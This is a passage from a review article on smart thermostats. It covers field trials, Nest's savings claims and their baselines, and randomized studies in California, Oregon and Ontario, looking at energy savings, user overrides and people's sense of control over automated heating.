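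The follow-up weakens the earlier verdict that the Nest had got engagement mostly right, because that engagement lasted only a few months. To keep people involved for longer, Yang and colleagues propose a mixed-initiative thermostat, in which either the person or the system can propose or start an action. The system would primarily try to save energy, and people could adjust for comfort within limits it set. This would give the system considerably more authority, and Yang and colleagues ask how a device could pursue its own goals without annoying or alienating its owner. The concern is reasonable, because some of these owners already found the Nest too controlling when it was only repeating their own adjustments, and in Nest Labs' trials before the launch, people were unhappy when the thermostat chose lower temperatures for them.

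Their more modest ideas leave the decision with the owner. A thermostat could suggest a specific schedule change, with an estimate of its effect and a button to accept it. Schedules could also expire, so that somebody had to renew them or choose more efficient ones. This might have helped one man in the follow-up, who could name two changes to his afternoon setpoints that would save energy but had forgotten to make them. It might have helped the optometrist's wife less. When she learned that the Nest had been running while she was out, she said she might start checking it before leaving the house, then quickly admitted that she wouldn't.

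Silent failures can also occur when the system asks for approval. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016), in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, interviewed people who had received suggested schedules by email. Two more mismatches emerged only in the final interview, about two months after the emails. One household had accepted a schedule that never took effect because of an unknown error, and kept using the old one without realising. In another, a woman had approved a schedule with a setback of 83°F, higher than she had expected. She had seen that figure on the thermostat several times and turned it down each time, without thinking to check the schedule. She suggested that the system should write to people who keep overriding a schedule they have accepted.

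## Field trials that varied how much the thermostat decides

The interviews with Nest owners could not isolate the effect of the learning. Researchers who build their own thermostats, or control how households use a commercial one, can vary how much the device decides. Five trials published between 2013 and 2018 cover three ways of dividing control: people control the heating themselves, the system suggests a change and waits for approval, or the system acts without approval.

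### Remote control and its limits

Nest owners liked adjusting the thermostat from a phone, which doesn't require the thermostat to learn anything. Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013) gave ten participants remote control of their thermostats, along with feedback on their energy use, and followed them for three months. The participants appreciated the remote control and managed their heating with 78.8 percent accuracy, a 6.3 percent improvement over not having the system. But they still wasted a lot of energy heating homes they had left for the day, which remote control can prevent only if people remember that the heating is on.

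The researchers then used data from this deployment to develop TherML, an algorithm that predicts occupancy from the GPS in a resident's phone with 92.1 percent accuracy. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show how people would react to the 7.9 percent of predictions that were wrong. An overall figure can also hide lopsided errors, as it did in one of the PreHeat homes. Koehler and colleagues recommend a mixed-initiative system that draws on both approaches.

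### Three thermostats for a changing price

When the price of energy changes every half hour, few people will adjust their heating by hand each time. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) tested three thermostats that responded to half-hourly prices. The trial ran in 30 British homes, ten for each design, over four weeks in February and March 2015. Prices ranged from 5p to 35p and followed British wholesale prices from a year earlier. Each household had a budget of £100. The researchers deducted its heating costs every day, and the household kept whatever remained at the end.

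All three designs had a schedule of hours when the heating could run and a "boost" button that turned it on for an hour. They differed in how the thermostat arrived at a temperature for each price.

| Design | What the person did | What the thermostat did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Set four sliders, which gave a temperature for each price band | Changed the setpoint as the price changed |
| Direct learning | Pressed plus or minus to show a preference at the current price | Updated its model of the person and heated to the temperature the model gave |
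| Indirect learning | Pressed plus or minus to choose a temperature | Held that temperature for an hour while updating its model, then switched to the model's temperature for the new price |

"Manual" is a slightly misleading name, because the thermostat applied people's settings automatically. The sliders in effect set a trigger-action rule, such as "if the price is high, heat to 17°C". The trial therefore compares a rule that people set with one that the system inferred.

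The direct-learning buttons could seem unresponsive. The algorithm used Bayesian inference, which combines new evidence with an existing estimate according to the weight of each, and it treated every press as a noisy sign of what the person wanted. A simplified example, ignoring price, shows the effect. Suppose that the current estimate is 19°C, with as much weight as four presses, and that each new press counts as a vote for 20°C. After $n$ presses the estimate is

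$$\frac{4 \times 19 + n \times 20}{4 + n}.$$

One press moves the setpoint only to 19.2°C, and it takes four to reach 19.5°C. An antiques dealer in the trial needed four presses to move the setpoint half a degree, and she guessed that the thermostat was counting in tenths.

Alan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the designs in how people used them, the temperatures they chose or the money they saved. On average, households with the indirect-learning thermostat spent £30 of their budget, against £55 in each of the other groups, and those with direct learning changed their schedules 48 times, against 18 times for those with the manual design. But homes within each group varied enormously, and ten homes per design are too few to separate the effect of a thermostat from that of insulation or family size, so the trial is weak evidence that the designs perform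 alike.

The exit interviews, held in 26 of the homes, reveal more about how well people understood the system. Most people who had an opinion about the learning knew that it related their chosen temperatures to prices. Others thought it learned the times of day at which they made changes, as a Nest does, although none of them had heard of the Nest. This mistake was more common with indirect learning. Two doctoral students in computer science made it, while the antiques dealer, who had direct learning, described the system correctly. Alan and colleagues suggest that people form better mental models when they see the result of the learning immediately. The indirect design was easier to operate because its buttons behaved normally, but this also hid what the algorithm was doing. Many of its users thought the thermostat returned to their previously saved setpoint after an hour.

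Everyone interviewed was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices by itself, and most felt in control, though one man with the manual design said overriding it had to be "very straightforward". The only two complaints about the temperatures the algorithm chose came from direct-learning households. The antiques dealer came home to a house that was far too warm. A teacher wanted it cooler at night and wanted the thermostat to "let me decide more". The algorithm accounted only for price, so it treated a cheap hour in the evening the same as one at 3 a.m.

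A rule that people set themselves could also surprise them. A woman with the manual thermostat found her house freezing and assumed the heating had broken. Then she saw that the price had reached 35p and changed her lowest setpoint.

The boost button, much like the exception flag Yang and Newman had proposed, gave people heat without affecting what the thermostat learned. Several people used it as intended, on unusually cold mornings, but one woman pressed it whenever the price fell to 5p. The algorithm was meant to learn preferences like her wish for extra heat at low prices, but the button kept hers out of the data.

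### Suggesting a schedule

Pisharoty writes in *ThermoCoach* that people get too little from programmable thermostats because the interfaces are difficult, people know little about how heating and cooling systems work, and they lose interest over time. The ThermoCoach system prepares a schedule for a household and asks whether to use it.

In the summer of 2014, researchers installed Nest thermostats, motion sensors and Bluetooth tags in homes in Virginia. One group of households programmed the Nest by hand. A second used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. A third also programmed by hand, but in August received an email from ThermoCoach with suggested schedules. Every household got Nest's monthly energy report, so that feedback alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

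By then ThermoCoach had six weeks of data and used it to estimate the probability that somebody would be home at each time of day. The email showed the current schedule next to three alternatives, which kept the household's usual temperatures but added setbacks, typically 4 or 8°F warmer, for periods when the home tended to be empty. They differed mainly in how long the setbacks lasted. "High Comfort" was listed with an estimated saving of 5 percent and a note that comfort would barely change, and "Super Energy Saver" with an estimated saving of 10 percent and a warning that comfort would decrease. People could activate a schedule with one click or edit it first.

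Over the 12-week trial, the homes that received suggestions saved 4.7 percent more energy than those that people programmed by hand, and 12.4 percent more than those using Nest's automation. Yang and colleagues repeat these figures from the project's 2015 analysis and also examine who changed their schedules. Fifteen of the 36 homes had begun with the same temperature all day and night. All six of those that received suggestions adopted setbacks, and none of the other nine did. If six of the fifteen homes had changed at random, the chance of it being exactly those six would be about 1 in 5,000. The researchers noticed this pattern only in a later analysis, but it is strong evidence that the emailed suggestions changed what people did.

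The comparison with Nest's automation is harder to interpret. Judging from the two savings figures, the automated homes used roughly 9 percent more energy than the ones people programmed themselves. But Auto-Schedule learned mainly from temperature adjustments, whereas ThermoCoach had a detailed record of when people were at home. The groups therefore differed both in the data the system had and in whether it asked before installing a schedule. To separate these effects, a trial would need another group in which ThermoCoach installed its schedules without asking. That group might have saved even more energy, since every home would have had a setback, or residents might have undone the savings by overriding the schedules.

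The comfort results come from the interviews. Of the 13 households that were offered suggestions, eight adopted one, and two of those eight reported discomfort. In one home the setback was too warm for the fish tank, and in the other a woman came home to a house she found quite hot. Both households revised their schedules and kept using them. Some people anticipated discomfort. Laura (the names are pseudonyms) had rabbits, and the system had proposed letting her house warm to 87°F because no people would be there. Emma refused a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flashes. Two of the households that declined said they lacked time, and one of these did not remember the email.

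Having several options gave people a sense of control. Jessica said the choice felt like "taking charge of our own actions". Tom liked it for almost the opposite reason, "because somebody was thinking for me". The system did the tedious work and left the decision to the household, so the two reactions are compatible. People could also edit the suggestions to add facts that the sensors had missed. Four homes edited a suggestion before activating it, and their new schedules were still more efficient than the old ones.

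However, people can approve a suggestion without making a well-informed choice. Jim had grown up believing that a constant temperature was most efficient. The suggestions persuaded him to try a setback, and he found it comfortable. Steven held the same belief and accepted "Super Energy Saver", the most ambitious option, but then reduced the setbacks to between 76 and 78°F, close to his usual 75°F. Patrick also chose "Super Energy Saver", and lowered its setback temperature after his wife found the house too warm. He said he would not believe in the promised 10 percent saving until somebody showed him how much energy he had used. The system never showed this, so people could judge a suggestion by how it felt but had little way of checking the savings.

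ThermoCoach also treated comfort as a fixed temperature that it could read from a household's existing schedule. *Reef* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2017) explores a later version of the idea that suggests new setpoints as well as new times.

### Control and surprise

In *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system*, Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson (2017) got a more complicated result than they expected, which was that people would feel less in control as the system did more by itself. That is a common claim about automation, and the Californian Nest owner who could not train his thermostat seems to fit it.

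Researchers installed electric heaters with motion and temperature sensors in every room of three homes for five to six months. Each midnight, an algorithm estimated the chance that someone would be in each room during every ten-minute period of the day and planned the heating accordingly, allowing time to warm the room beforehand. Residents had a phone app for changing temperatures, entering periods away and rating their control over the heating from 1 (none) to 7 (absolute). The researchers deliberately told residents little about what the automation could do.

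The average rating was 4.3. Ratings were slightly higher while the system was carrying out its own plans, which suggests that automation itself did not reduce the sense of control. The lowest average, 2.3, came from a couple whose flat stayed warm without much heating. One of them, Mildred, said it was "not really control because I am not doing anything".

Low ratings often followed a surprise or a delay. Carl often worked late, and the system inferred a habit from this and would turn on his lounge heater at two in the morning on nights when he had gone to bed. Diane felt "very in control" when the heaters responded at once, but not in control at all when they took a few minutes. She and her partner Paul once came home to find every heater on. Paul never used the app to warm the flat before he arrived, partly because he worried that a heater might start a fire with nobody there.

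Kruusimagi and colleagues conclude that people feel in control when the heating, their preferences and the response to their commands match what they expect. This explains the ratings better than the amount of automation does. The amount of automation can still matter, though, because heating that comes on by itself creates more occasions for a mismatch than heating that only responds to a switch.

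The ratings also have two weaknesses as a test. First, people gave over 400 of them but opened the rating screen only twice without having just changed the temperature, so the ratings mostly describe moments when someone had intervened and barely cover the long periods when the heating worked unnoticed. Second, residents often did not know that the system was making plans. Diane and Paul attributed automatic heating to randomness or faults. People are unlikely to resent handing over decisions that they don't know a system is making. The trial is evidence against the simple claim that automation in itself erodes control, but it cannot show how people feel when they fully understand how much a system decides. John, Mildred's partner, thought he would have trusted the system more if he had known how it worked.

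The system in the same trial was bad at asking residents for input. When it detected somebody in a room it had expected to be empty, it sent a notification asking whether the heating should be on. It also sent reminders to rate the temperature. Households received an average of 6.8 of these notifications per day, and residents opened 1.8 percent of them. Diane could also tell from the heating questions, while she was at work, when Paul had got out of bed. Kruusimagi and colleagues recommend asking when people have a reason to answer, for example when the system is about to warm an empty home and the residents might be late. Otherwise, they recommend that the system learn from the changes people make unprompted. This spares people the questions, but the system then has to treat a lack of corrections as approval, which caused difficulties for Auto-Schedule.

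### Cheap hours within limits

In *Assisted Shifting of Electricity Use*, Jensen, Kjeldskov and Skov (2018) studied eight rural Danish households with electric heat pumps, four for 18 months and four for six. The households knew that a system was running their heating, and each set its limits in an app called HeatDial by entering a preferred temperature and the lowest and highest temperatures it would accept. The system then ran the heat pump when electricity was cheapest, using market prices, the weather forecast and a thermal model of the house.

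On one April day, a household had chosen a temperature of 19°C, with limits of 18 and 23°C. The system heated the house at about five in the morning, when electricity was cheap, and left the heat pump on standby from seven to ten. It ran the pump again as the house neared 18°C and the price fell. After ten at night, it warmed the house above 19°C so the stored heat would last into the expensive hours of the next morning. The system aimed to shift electricity use to cheaper hours, not to reduce it.

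Average savings ranged from 6.2 to 16.9 percent per household. (The paper's text gives 6.8 percent as the minimum, but its figures include one home at 6.24.) These were savings on price, and the electricity itself made up only about 15 percent of a Danish bill. The rest was taxes, duties and subscription charges. If the percentages refer to the market price, which is what the system could influence, the largest saving was about 2.5 percent of the full bill. Homes with wider temperature limits did not reliably save more. The household that saved most allowed an average range of 3°C, while the one with the widest range, 6.4°C, saved 6.9 percent. Insulation, radiators, floor heating and the timing of showers also affected savings.

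Jensen and colleagues group the households' experiences under convenience, control and complexity. Convenience was the main attraction, because nobody wanted to watch electricity prices. One parent said that "the more automatic the system is, the easier it is for us". Temperatures differed from the preferred setting by only 0.8 to 2.7°C on average, so most people barely noticed the shifting. All eight households kept the system to the end of the trial.

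They also wanted control over the temperature, though not over the hours when the pump ran. Some described the limits as a contract with the system. Over time, most narrowed the range even though they had felt no uncomfortable swings. One household with slow floor heating feared that the house would take a day or two to recover if the temperature ever fell to a low limit. Half of the households kept using the app regularly, often just to check that the heating was working, and half kept their own logs of the heat pump's performance. For these people, supervising the automation became a routine. In most homes one person did this, and the others asked that person for changes.

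The complexity arose because householders could not express all their needs with three temperatures. Comfort varied with the wind, the sun and what people were doing, and some wanted warm living rooms and cool bedrooms. The limits were also hard to understand. One householder thought a wider range reduced electricity use, because the displayed price went down. Another family needed plenty of hot water on Sunday mornings to bathe four small children. At first the father turned up the preferred temperature a few hours beforehand to make the pump run, and later the mother found a way to switch HeatDial off until the baths were over. A man in another home sometimes put the temperature sensor in the fridge to make the heat pump warm the house faster. Like the Nest owner who rationed his adjustments, these people were working around a system that gave them no direct way to ask for what they wanted.

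### Acting, suggesting and leaving it to people

The trials differ less in how much the system automated than in which decisions it took over.

| Trial | Homes or participants, and duration | What people decided | What the system decided without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler and colleagues, remote control | 10 participants, 3 months | Temperatures and times | Nothing |
| Yang and colleagues, ThermoCoach group | 13 homes, 12 weeks | Whether to adopt or edit a suggested schedule | Nothing |
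| Alan and colleagues, manual design | 10 homes, 4 weeks | Heating hours, and temperatures for each price | When to apply each temperature |
| Alan and colleagues, learning designs | 20 homes, 4 weeks | Heating hours and corrections | Temperatures for each price |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 homes, 6 or 18 months | A preferred temperature and its limits | When to run the heat pump |
| Kruusimagi and colleagues | 3 homes, 5–6 months | Corrections and periods away | When to heat each room, and how much |

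People readily let the system decide when the results stayed within limits they had chosen. The Danish households did not care which hours the heat pump ran as long as the house stayed comfortable. But Carl objected to when his heater ran, because it disturbed him at night and warmed a room he wasn't using. In the British price trial, people complained about temperatures that a model had chosen using too little information. A system can therefore act by itself with few objections if people can state their limits and it can reliably stay within them, but it runs into trouble when it has to infer those limits from behaviour.

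Suggesting changes to people had the best result in a direct comparison, but the evidence is one email sent in one summer. It worked for people who would never have programmed a setback themselves, and it left them free to refuse a bad one. However, nothing happens unless somebody reads the message. ThermoCoach sent a single suggestion for a whole schedule and showed people what they could save. The notifications about single rooms arrived several times a day and offered little in return. The low response to them is evidence against frequent, unrewarding questions more than against suggestions in general.

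Manual control surprised people least but relied on their attention. Koehler's participants heated empty homes even though they carried a remote control, and the Virginia homes that received no suggestions kept their constant temperatures. Even so, people who programmed the Nest by hand apparently used less energy than those who let it learn, so poor automation can be worse than an imperfect manual schedule.

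The samples are too small and unusual to settle how large these differences are. The ThermoCoach study distributed over 27,000 flyers and door hangers and ended up with 36 households, 25 of which included someone with a master's degree or doctorate. Most participants already wanted to save energy. The British households could keep up to £100 if they used less heating, so they had more reason than most to pay attention to prices. With only three homes, Kruusimagi and colleagues could describe what happened but not test statistically what caused it.

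Novelty probably favours manual control and suggestions, since both depend on attention and people pay most attention to a thermostat when it is new. In the three-home trial, people checked the app often in the first months and much less later. Half of the Danish households used HeatDial mostly just after the researchers introduced it. A short trial puts a learning system at a disadvantage, because the system has little data at first and makes its early mistakes while people are watching. Over a year, its predictions may improve and its owners may stop checking them, as many Nest owners did, but a four-week trial is too short to measure either change.

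## Energy savings and overrides measured across many homes

Utility bills and thermostat logs can cover hundreds or thousands of homes for months at a time. Researchers can use them to determine whether a thermostat saved energy, which many Nest owners in the interviews could not tell. The answer depends heavily on what researchers compare the thermostat with. The logs record every turn of the dial but not why somebody turned it.

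### Nest's savings and the 90th-percentile baseline

Nest Labs redesigned Auto-Schedule in 2014 to save more energy. It wanted to do this without imposing temperatures that people had not chosen, because doing so had backfired in its pre-launch trials. To estimate the savings, the company ran the old and new algorithms on people's dial turns from the first four weeks after installation and calculated how much each learned schedule would save. The simulated savings were 23.1 percent on cooling and 19.5 percent on heating for the new version, compared with 17.0 and 13.9 percent for the old one.

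All four figures are savings relative to a thermostat held day and night at the 90th percentile of the user's own temperature settings. In the heating season, the user sets the thermostat higher than that no more than a tenth of the time. Someone with an ordinary manual thermostat might well choose a lower temperature or turn the heating down at bedtime.

Suppose a household's winter schedule is 70°F for three hours in the evening, 67°F for 13 hours and 62°F for eight hours overnight. The average is 65.7°F, and the 90th percentile is 70°F because the warmest setting covers slightly more than a tenth of the day. Suppose also that it is 40°F outside and that heating use is proportional to the gap between the setpoint and the outdoor temperature. The saving then depends on how the household would have set the thermostat without the schedule.

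| Without the schedule, the household would have | Average setpoint | Saving from the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Held 70°F day and night (the 90th percentile) | 70.0°F | 14% |
| Held 67°F day and night | 67.0°F | 5% |
| Held 67°F by day and turned it down to 62°F for eight hours at night | 65.3°F | None (it uses about 1% more) |

Some homes resemble Nest's baseline. Many households in the ThermoCoach study began with a constant temperature, although it may not have been close to the warmest they would ever choose. Nest Labs calls its method standard, cites an outside analysis in support, and warns that the figures are not a guarantee.

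The baseline is more useful for comparing two algorithms, since both are measured against it. The improvement of about six percentage points is therefore better supported than either total. But the schedules were only simulated, so nobody could turn the heating back up when a setback went on too long. The dial turns also came from people who had switched Auto-Schedule off, who may differ from those who keep it on.

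The white paper also cites an earlier Nest study of thermostats in actual use, in which Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away together saved 19.8 percent on cooling and 16.2 percent on heating in peak season. These savings were again measured against a constant 90th-percentile temperature. The conclusion describes them as savings "compared to having no schedule", but many people without a schedule adjust their thermostats by hand.

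### A placebo-controlled trial

Nest Labs also tested the redesign on people for six weeks in late summer, when most participants were running their air conditioning. It told all of them that they were getting a new version of Auto-Schedule, but only half got the new algorithm. The other half, the placebo group, got the original.

| Result | Original algorithm (placebo) | Enhanced Auto-Schedule |
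|---|---|---|
| Average temperature adjustments | 33.31 | 30.74 |
| Average schedule edits | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Preferred the "new" version | 36% | 46% |
| No preference | 50% | 38% |
| Preferred the previous version | 14% | 16% |

People with the new algorithm made 8 percent fewer adjustments and 31 percent fewer schedule edits. The drop in schedule edits was about one edit for every two users over six weeks. Nest Labs does not give the number of participants or any margin of error, so some or all of these differences could be due to chance.

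In the survey, which 83 percent of participants answered, 46 percent of the group that received the new algorithm preferred it. So did more than a third of the placebo group, who had never received it. Without the placebo group, the 46 percent would have looked like strong approval of the redesign, but only about 10 percentage points of it can reflect the algorithm itself.

Fewer adjustments are some evidence of satisfaction. Both groups expected an improvement, so expectations alone cannot explain the difference. But people also leave a thermostat alone when they don't know what it is doing, as several of the Nest owners in the interviews did. In the survey, about the same share of each group preferred the previous version. The trial suggests that the new schedules needed slightly less correction, but it doesn't test the simulated savings because the white paper reports no energy use from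 it.

### A randomised experiment in California

A better baseline is a group of similar households that keep their old thermostats and use them however they like. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) analysed two experiments that included such a group, with 1,385 California households in total. Their data cover 18 months from July 2012 and include more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings.

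The thermostat was a programmable Honeywell model, not a Nest, and its users wrote the schedule themselves. *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (2021), an earlier draft by the same researchers, describes its features. People could control it from a phone and switch to an energy-saving setting when they went out. The thermostat learned how quickly the home warmed and cooled so it could time the schedule's changes. It also showed users how their settings compared with those of similar households. If somebody made a temporary change that saved energy, it asked whether to make it permanent. The experiments therefore tested a good programmable thermostat with remote control and some encouragement to save, not a learned schedule.

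Recruiters signed up homeowners at malls, markets and festivals. Of the 689 households randomly assigned a free thermostat, 503 had it installed, 128 declined, and 58 had problems such as incompatible equipment. Simply comparing the 503 with everyone else would be misleading, because people who go through with an installation may differ from those who don't. Brandon and colleagues instead used the random assignment to estimate the effect. In its simplest form, the calculation is

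$$\text{effect of installing} = \frac{\text{change in the assigned group} - \text{change in the control group}}{\text{share of the assigned group that installed}}.$$

Of the 689 homes assigned a thermostat, 503 had one, a share of 0.73. If energy use fell by 0.73 percent more in the whole assigned group than in the control group, the estimated saving in homes with the thermostat would be 1 percent. The full model also adjusts for the weather, the time, and fixed differences between households.

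In the paper's latest revision, from November 2024, the thermostat reduced electricity use by an estimated 0.09 percent and increased gas use by an estimated 1.70 percent. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3 percent on electricity and 4.0 percent on gas for homes like these. The percentages are smaller than in most advertising partly because they cover all the energy used in the home, whereas manufacturers usually quote savings on heating and cooling alone.

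The experiments are good evidence against large savings, but a modest saving is still possible. According to the 2021 draft, the data rule out savings larger than 4.3 percent for electricity and 2.9 percent for gas with 95 percent confidence. The engineers' prediction for gas is above the limit, but their prediction for electricity is well below it, so the experiments cannot show that the electricity prediction was wrong.

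Brandon and colleagues attribute the missing savings to how people used the device. On average, people programmed schedules that were in line with government recommendations for saving energy. But households overrode these schedules nearly 1.7 times a day, typically with a less efficient temperature. The researchers reproduced the savings engineers had predicted when they compared only the households that chose efficient settings with the control group. They warn against treating this comparison as causal, because people chose those settings after receiving the thermostat, and some of these households may have been more frugal than the rest.

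The override figure comes from a log of 372 households, all with the new thermostat, which stops in January 2013, little more than a third of the way through the period of the energy data. In their simplest form, the engineering models compare a perfectly programmed smart thermostat with an old one that stays at a fixed temperature. The predicted savings could fail to appear because people overrode the new thermostat, or because people with the old one were already turning it down when they went out. Brandon and colleagues had no information about the old thermostats, so they could not measure how much each explanation contributed. The word "dumb" in their earlier title is also unfair to some users, because a person who turns up the heating in a cold room has wasted nothing, even if the modelers assumed that they would put up with the cold.

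### Nest and Lyric in Oregon

Energy Trust of Oregon, which administers energy-efficiency programmes, tested the Nest against another smart thermostat, the Honeywell Lyric, in homes with gas furnaces. Lieb, Dimetrosky and Rubado report in *Thriller in Asilomar* that Nest owners used 34 therms less gas a year than a comparison group, or about 6 percent of the gas they used for heating. Lyric owners used 29 therms more, an increase of about 5 percent.

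The design was weaker than the Californian one. A gas company emailed 22,000 customers, and the organisers randomly assigned those who qualified to either a Nest or a Lyric. Participants paid $19 for the thermostat after a rebate, but had to install it themselves or find a contractor. Only about a third of those who qualified bought one. The comparison group was made up of customers nobody had contacted, so it probably included many people with no interest in smart thermostats.

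A second analysis covered everyone assigned to each brand, whether or not they bought the device. This removes the bias from who chose to buy one, but everyone assigned had still expressed interest in the pilot, unlike the comparison group. The results again showed a saving for the Nest, of 40 therms, and an increase for the Lyric, of 55. But so few of these people had bought a thermostat that the estimates were very imprecise, and neither was statistically significant. The 90 percent confidence interval for the Nest ran from an increase of 21 therms to a saving of 100.

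The difference between the two brands is more convincing than the saving for either one. Owners of both had volunteered for the same programme, so enthusiasm for saving energy cannot easily explain why one group's gas use fell and the other's rose. But the billing data after installation covered only late January to October 2015, so the annual figures are based on part of one heating season. According to Apex Analytics' *Energy Trust of Oregon Smart Thermostat Pilot Evaluation* (2016), Energy Trust's own staff analysed the billing data, although Apex Analytics and two outside experts reviewed the analysis.

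The Nest's advantage may not have come from its learning. Its Auto-Away feature was on by default, and 88 percent of Nest owners left it on. The Lyric used the owner's phone location to detect absences, but owners had to set this up themselves. Only 57 percent had done so by the first survey, in January, and 50 percent had it on at the second, in May. Half of the Lyric owners in the first survey also reported problems after installation, such as a lost Wi-Fi connection or trouble with the schedule. The Lyric was new at the time, and Honeywell later improved it.

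These results are compatible with the Nest's poor performance in the ThermoCoach study because that study compared different ways of using a Nest to cool a house, while the Oregon pilot compared the Nest with the thermostat that had previously controlled the heating. Nest owners in Oregon who had replaced a manual or unprogrammed thermostat seemed to save more than those who already had temperature setbacks, as one would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

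In the Oregon surveys, daily adjustments fell by 60 percent among Nest owners and by 35 percent among Lyric owners between January and May. Some decline was likely in both groups as the weather warmed. Lieb and colleagues take the Lyric owners' continued adjustments as a sign that they could not rely on the device. Nest owners, whose adjustments fell more, were also much happier with their thermostats. Over 65 percent gave them the top rating, compared with 24 percent of Lyric owners. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how comfortable they found their homes.

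### How often, when and for how long people override

Ecobee, an Ontario thermostat company, lets its customers share anonymised data with researchers. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used five-minute records from more than 27,000 of its thermostats. They focused on about 1,400 single-occupant homes (1,401 in their chart of daily changes, 1,410 in the text) to avoid mixing different people's behaviour.

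The average person in these homes changed the temperature by hand 0.9 times a day, close to the 0.7 to 0.8 adjustments a day made by the two groups in Nest's six-week trial. The 0.9 figure probably overstates how often a typical owner intervenes, because the researchers included only homes with at least ten manual changes, which left out people who almost never touched their thermostats.

Manual changes were most common at times when schedules usually switch.

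| When people changed the temperature | How long the change lasted | Kane and Sharma's possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-morning on weekdays | 6–12 hours for people who stayed at home | Turning it down before leaving early, or spending the day at home |
| Early evening | 1.5–3 hours | Dissatisfaction with the automated temperature after work |
| Late evening | 6–12 hours, overnight | Going to bed early, or staying up late |

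The long overrides affect energy use disproportionately, because a single temperature change before bed may last for a third of the day. Many manual changes saved energy, and only 58 percent of those in the cooling season and 57 percent in the heating season increased energy use. In California, overrides were typically less efficient than the schedule, so the balance may vary with the device and the household.

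Over half of the manual changes replaced a temperature that the same user had set earlier, so these changes were not strictly overrides of the automation. If that proportion holds for all the manual changes, people overrode the automation fewer than 0.45 times a day. About 30 percent of the changes followed a scheduled switch to the "Home" or "Sleep" setting. People rarely overrode changes triggered by the thermostat's occupancy sensors, which might mean that they trusted this feature, but there were few such changes to override.

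Kane and Sharma also measured how quickly people reacted when they were at home. Among those who eventually corrected the temperature by 2°F in the direction that used more energy, half did so within about 28 minutes. For corrections of 8°F, half came within 15 minutes. A utility that wants to reduce demand for an hour could therefore expect fewer overrides if it changed the setpoint by a small amount.

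About a quarter of the manual changes came within ten minutes of the previous change in setpoint, too soon for the room to have become uncomfortable. Kane and Sharma suggest that these people noticed the switch or knew it was coming, and were responding to what the thermostat was about to do.

### What an override means

Kane and Sharma modeled reaction times by assuming that people who changed the temperature while at home were trying to get comfortable, and they call the size of the change the "degree of discomfort". This simplification is reasonable for predicting when people will override a setback, but riskier for a thermostat that learns from overrides, because an override can have many causes.

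Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 studies from fields including engineering, psychology and sociology in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*. They found that each field tends to interpret overrides differently. Control engineers may treat an override as a prediction error, while thermal comfort researchers may treat it as discomfort. Researchers who study how people use computers may see someone correcting a system they cannot understand. Research on households may reveal a dispute over who controls the heating, and research on energy poverty may reveal an attempt to keep the bill down. Several of these explanations can be true of the same override.

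A thermostat log might show that somebody turned the setting down from 70 to 67°F at 7 p.m. on a winter Tuesday. Several explanations could fit this entry, but they call for different responses.

| Why the person turned it down | What would help |
|---|---|
| Discomfort: cooking has made the room too hot | Lower the temperature for tonight only |
| Prediction error: the thermostat expected people to be home, but they go out on Tuesdays | Add a setback on Tuesday evenings |
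| Repair: the thermostat learned 70°F from a guest | Delete the learned setting |
| Dispute: another resident turned it up an hour ago | Learn nothing until the residents agree |
| Cost: a large bill arrived this morning | Suggest lower temperatures throughout the week |

An algorithm that learns "67°F at 7 p.m. on Tuesdays" from this entry would be right about the time in the second case, but might still heat an empty house. In the fourth case, it would follow one resident's preference over the other's. More entries of the same kind would not necessarily help, because a couple can disagree about the temperature every Tuesday.

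Kane and Sharma found that people reacted at similar speeds in single-occupant homes and in the full dataset, and concluded that social factors had little effect on timing. Disputes could still be common, because the log does not identify who pressed the button. Two people undoing each other's changes can look like one person searching for the right temperature.

To separate the explanations, Korus-Du and colleagues recommend combining the log with indoor temperatures, the reasons for the system's actions, and residents' accounts. They found that few studies combine these over a long period. They also warn that low energy use can be a sign of hardship. A study that measured only gas use would count a household as a success even if it turned the heating down because it could not afford to stay warm.

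### Automatic responses to electricity prices in Ontario

An experiment in Ontario linked overrides to indoor temperatures, and its automation worked as intended. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied Ecobee owners whose electricity cost more at certain times of day. In August 2019 the company invited a randomly chosen group of them to switch on a set of new features, including one that responds to these prices. This feature cools the house while electricity is cheap, then lets it get warmer during the expensive hours. Owners choose how far it can go on a scale from 1 (no price response) to 5, and the default is 4.

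The analysis covered 1,319 thermostats in the invited group and 814 in the control group. The feature cut the air conditioner's running time by about 44 minutes, or 88 percent, in the most expensive period, from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. During those hours, the average gap between the indoor temperature and the one people preferred grew by only 0.20 to 0.25 degrees. Most of the added discomfort was in homes where people were usually in during the day. The other two-thirds of households saved energy with no measurable loss of comfort, largely because nobody was home.

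People seldom overrode the feature. Overrides cancelled out its savings on the days they happened, but those days were too few to make much difference overall. Temperature records give good evidence that discomfort caused many of the overrides, which a log of button presses alone could not have shown. The gap between the actual and preferred temperatures rose quickly just before an override.

Blonz and colleagues also checked for less obvious reactions. Motion-sensor data showed no sign that people were leaving home to escape the heat, and few owners changed the feature's settings or turned it off. These checks make the low number of overrides stronger evidence of acceptance than the drop in adjustments in Nest's trial. Some people may still not have noticed the change, but the temperature difference was so small that this would do them little harm.

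The feature had an easier task than Auto-Schedule because it did not need to infer a habit from people's adjustments. The company knew the prices in advance, and owners had already programmed the temperatures they wanted and could limit how far the thermostat departed from them. The Danish households that let a system run their heat pumps when electricity was cheap had accepted a similar arrangement.

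The Ontario result does not contradict the lack of savings in California. The California households replaced an old thermostat and, as Blonz and colleagues note, paid the same price for electricity at all hours. The Ontario households had owned a smart thermostat for at least a year, and the experiment measured the effect of adding one feature to it. They had also volunteered to share their data, so they may not be typical of thermostat owners.

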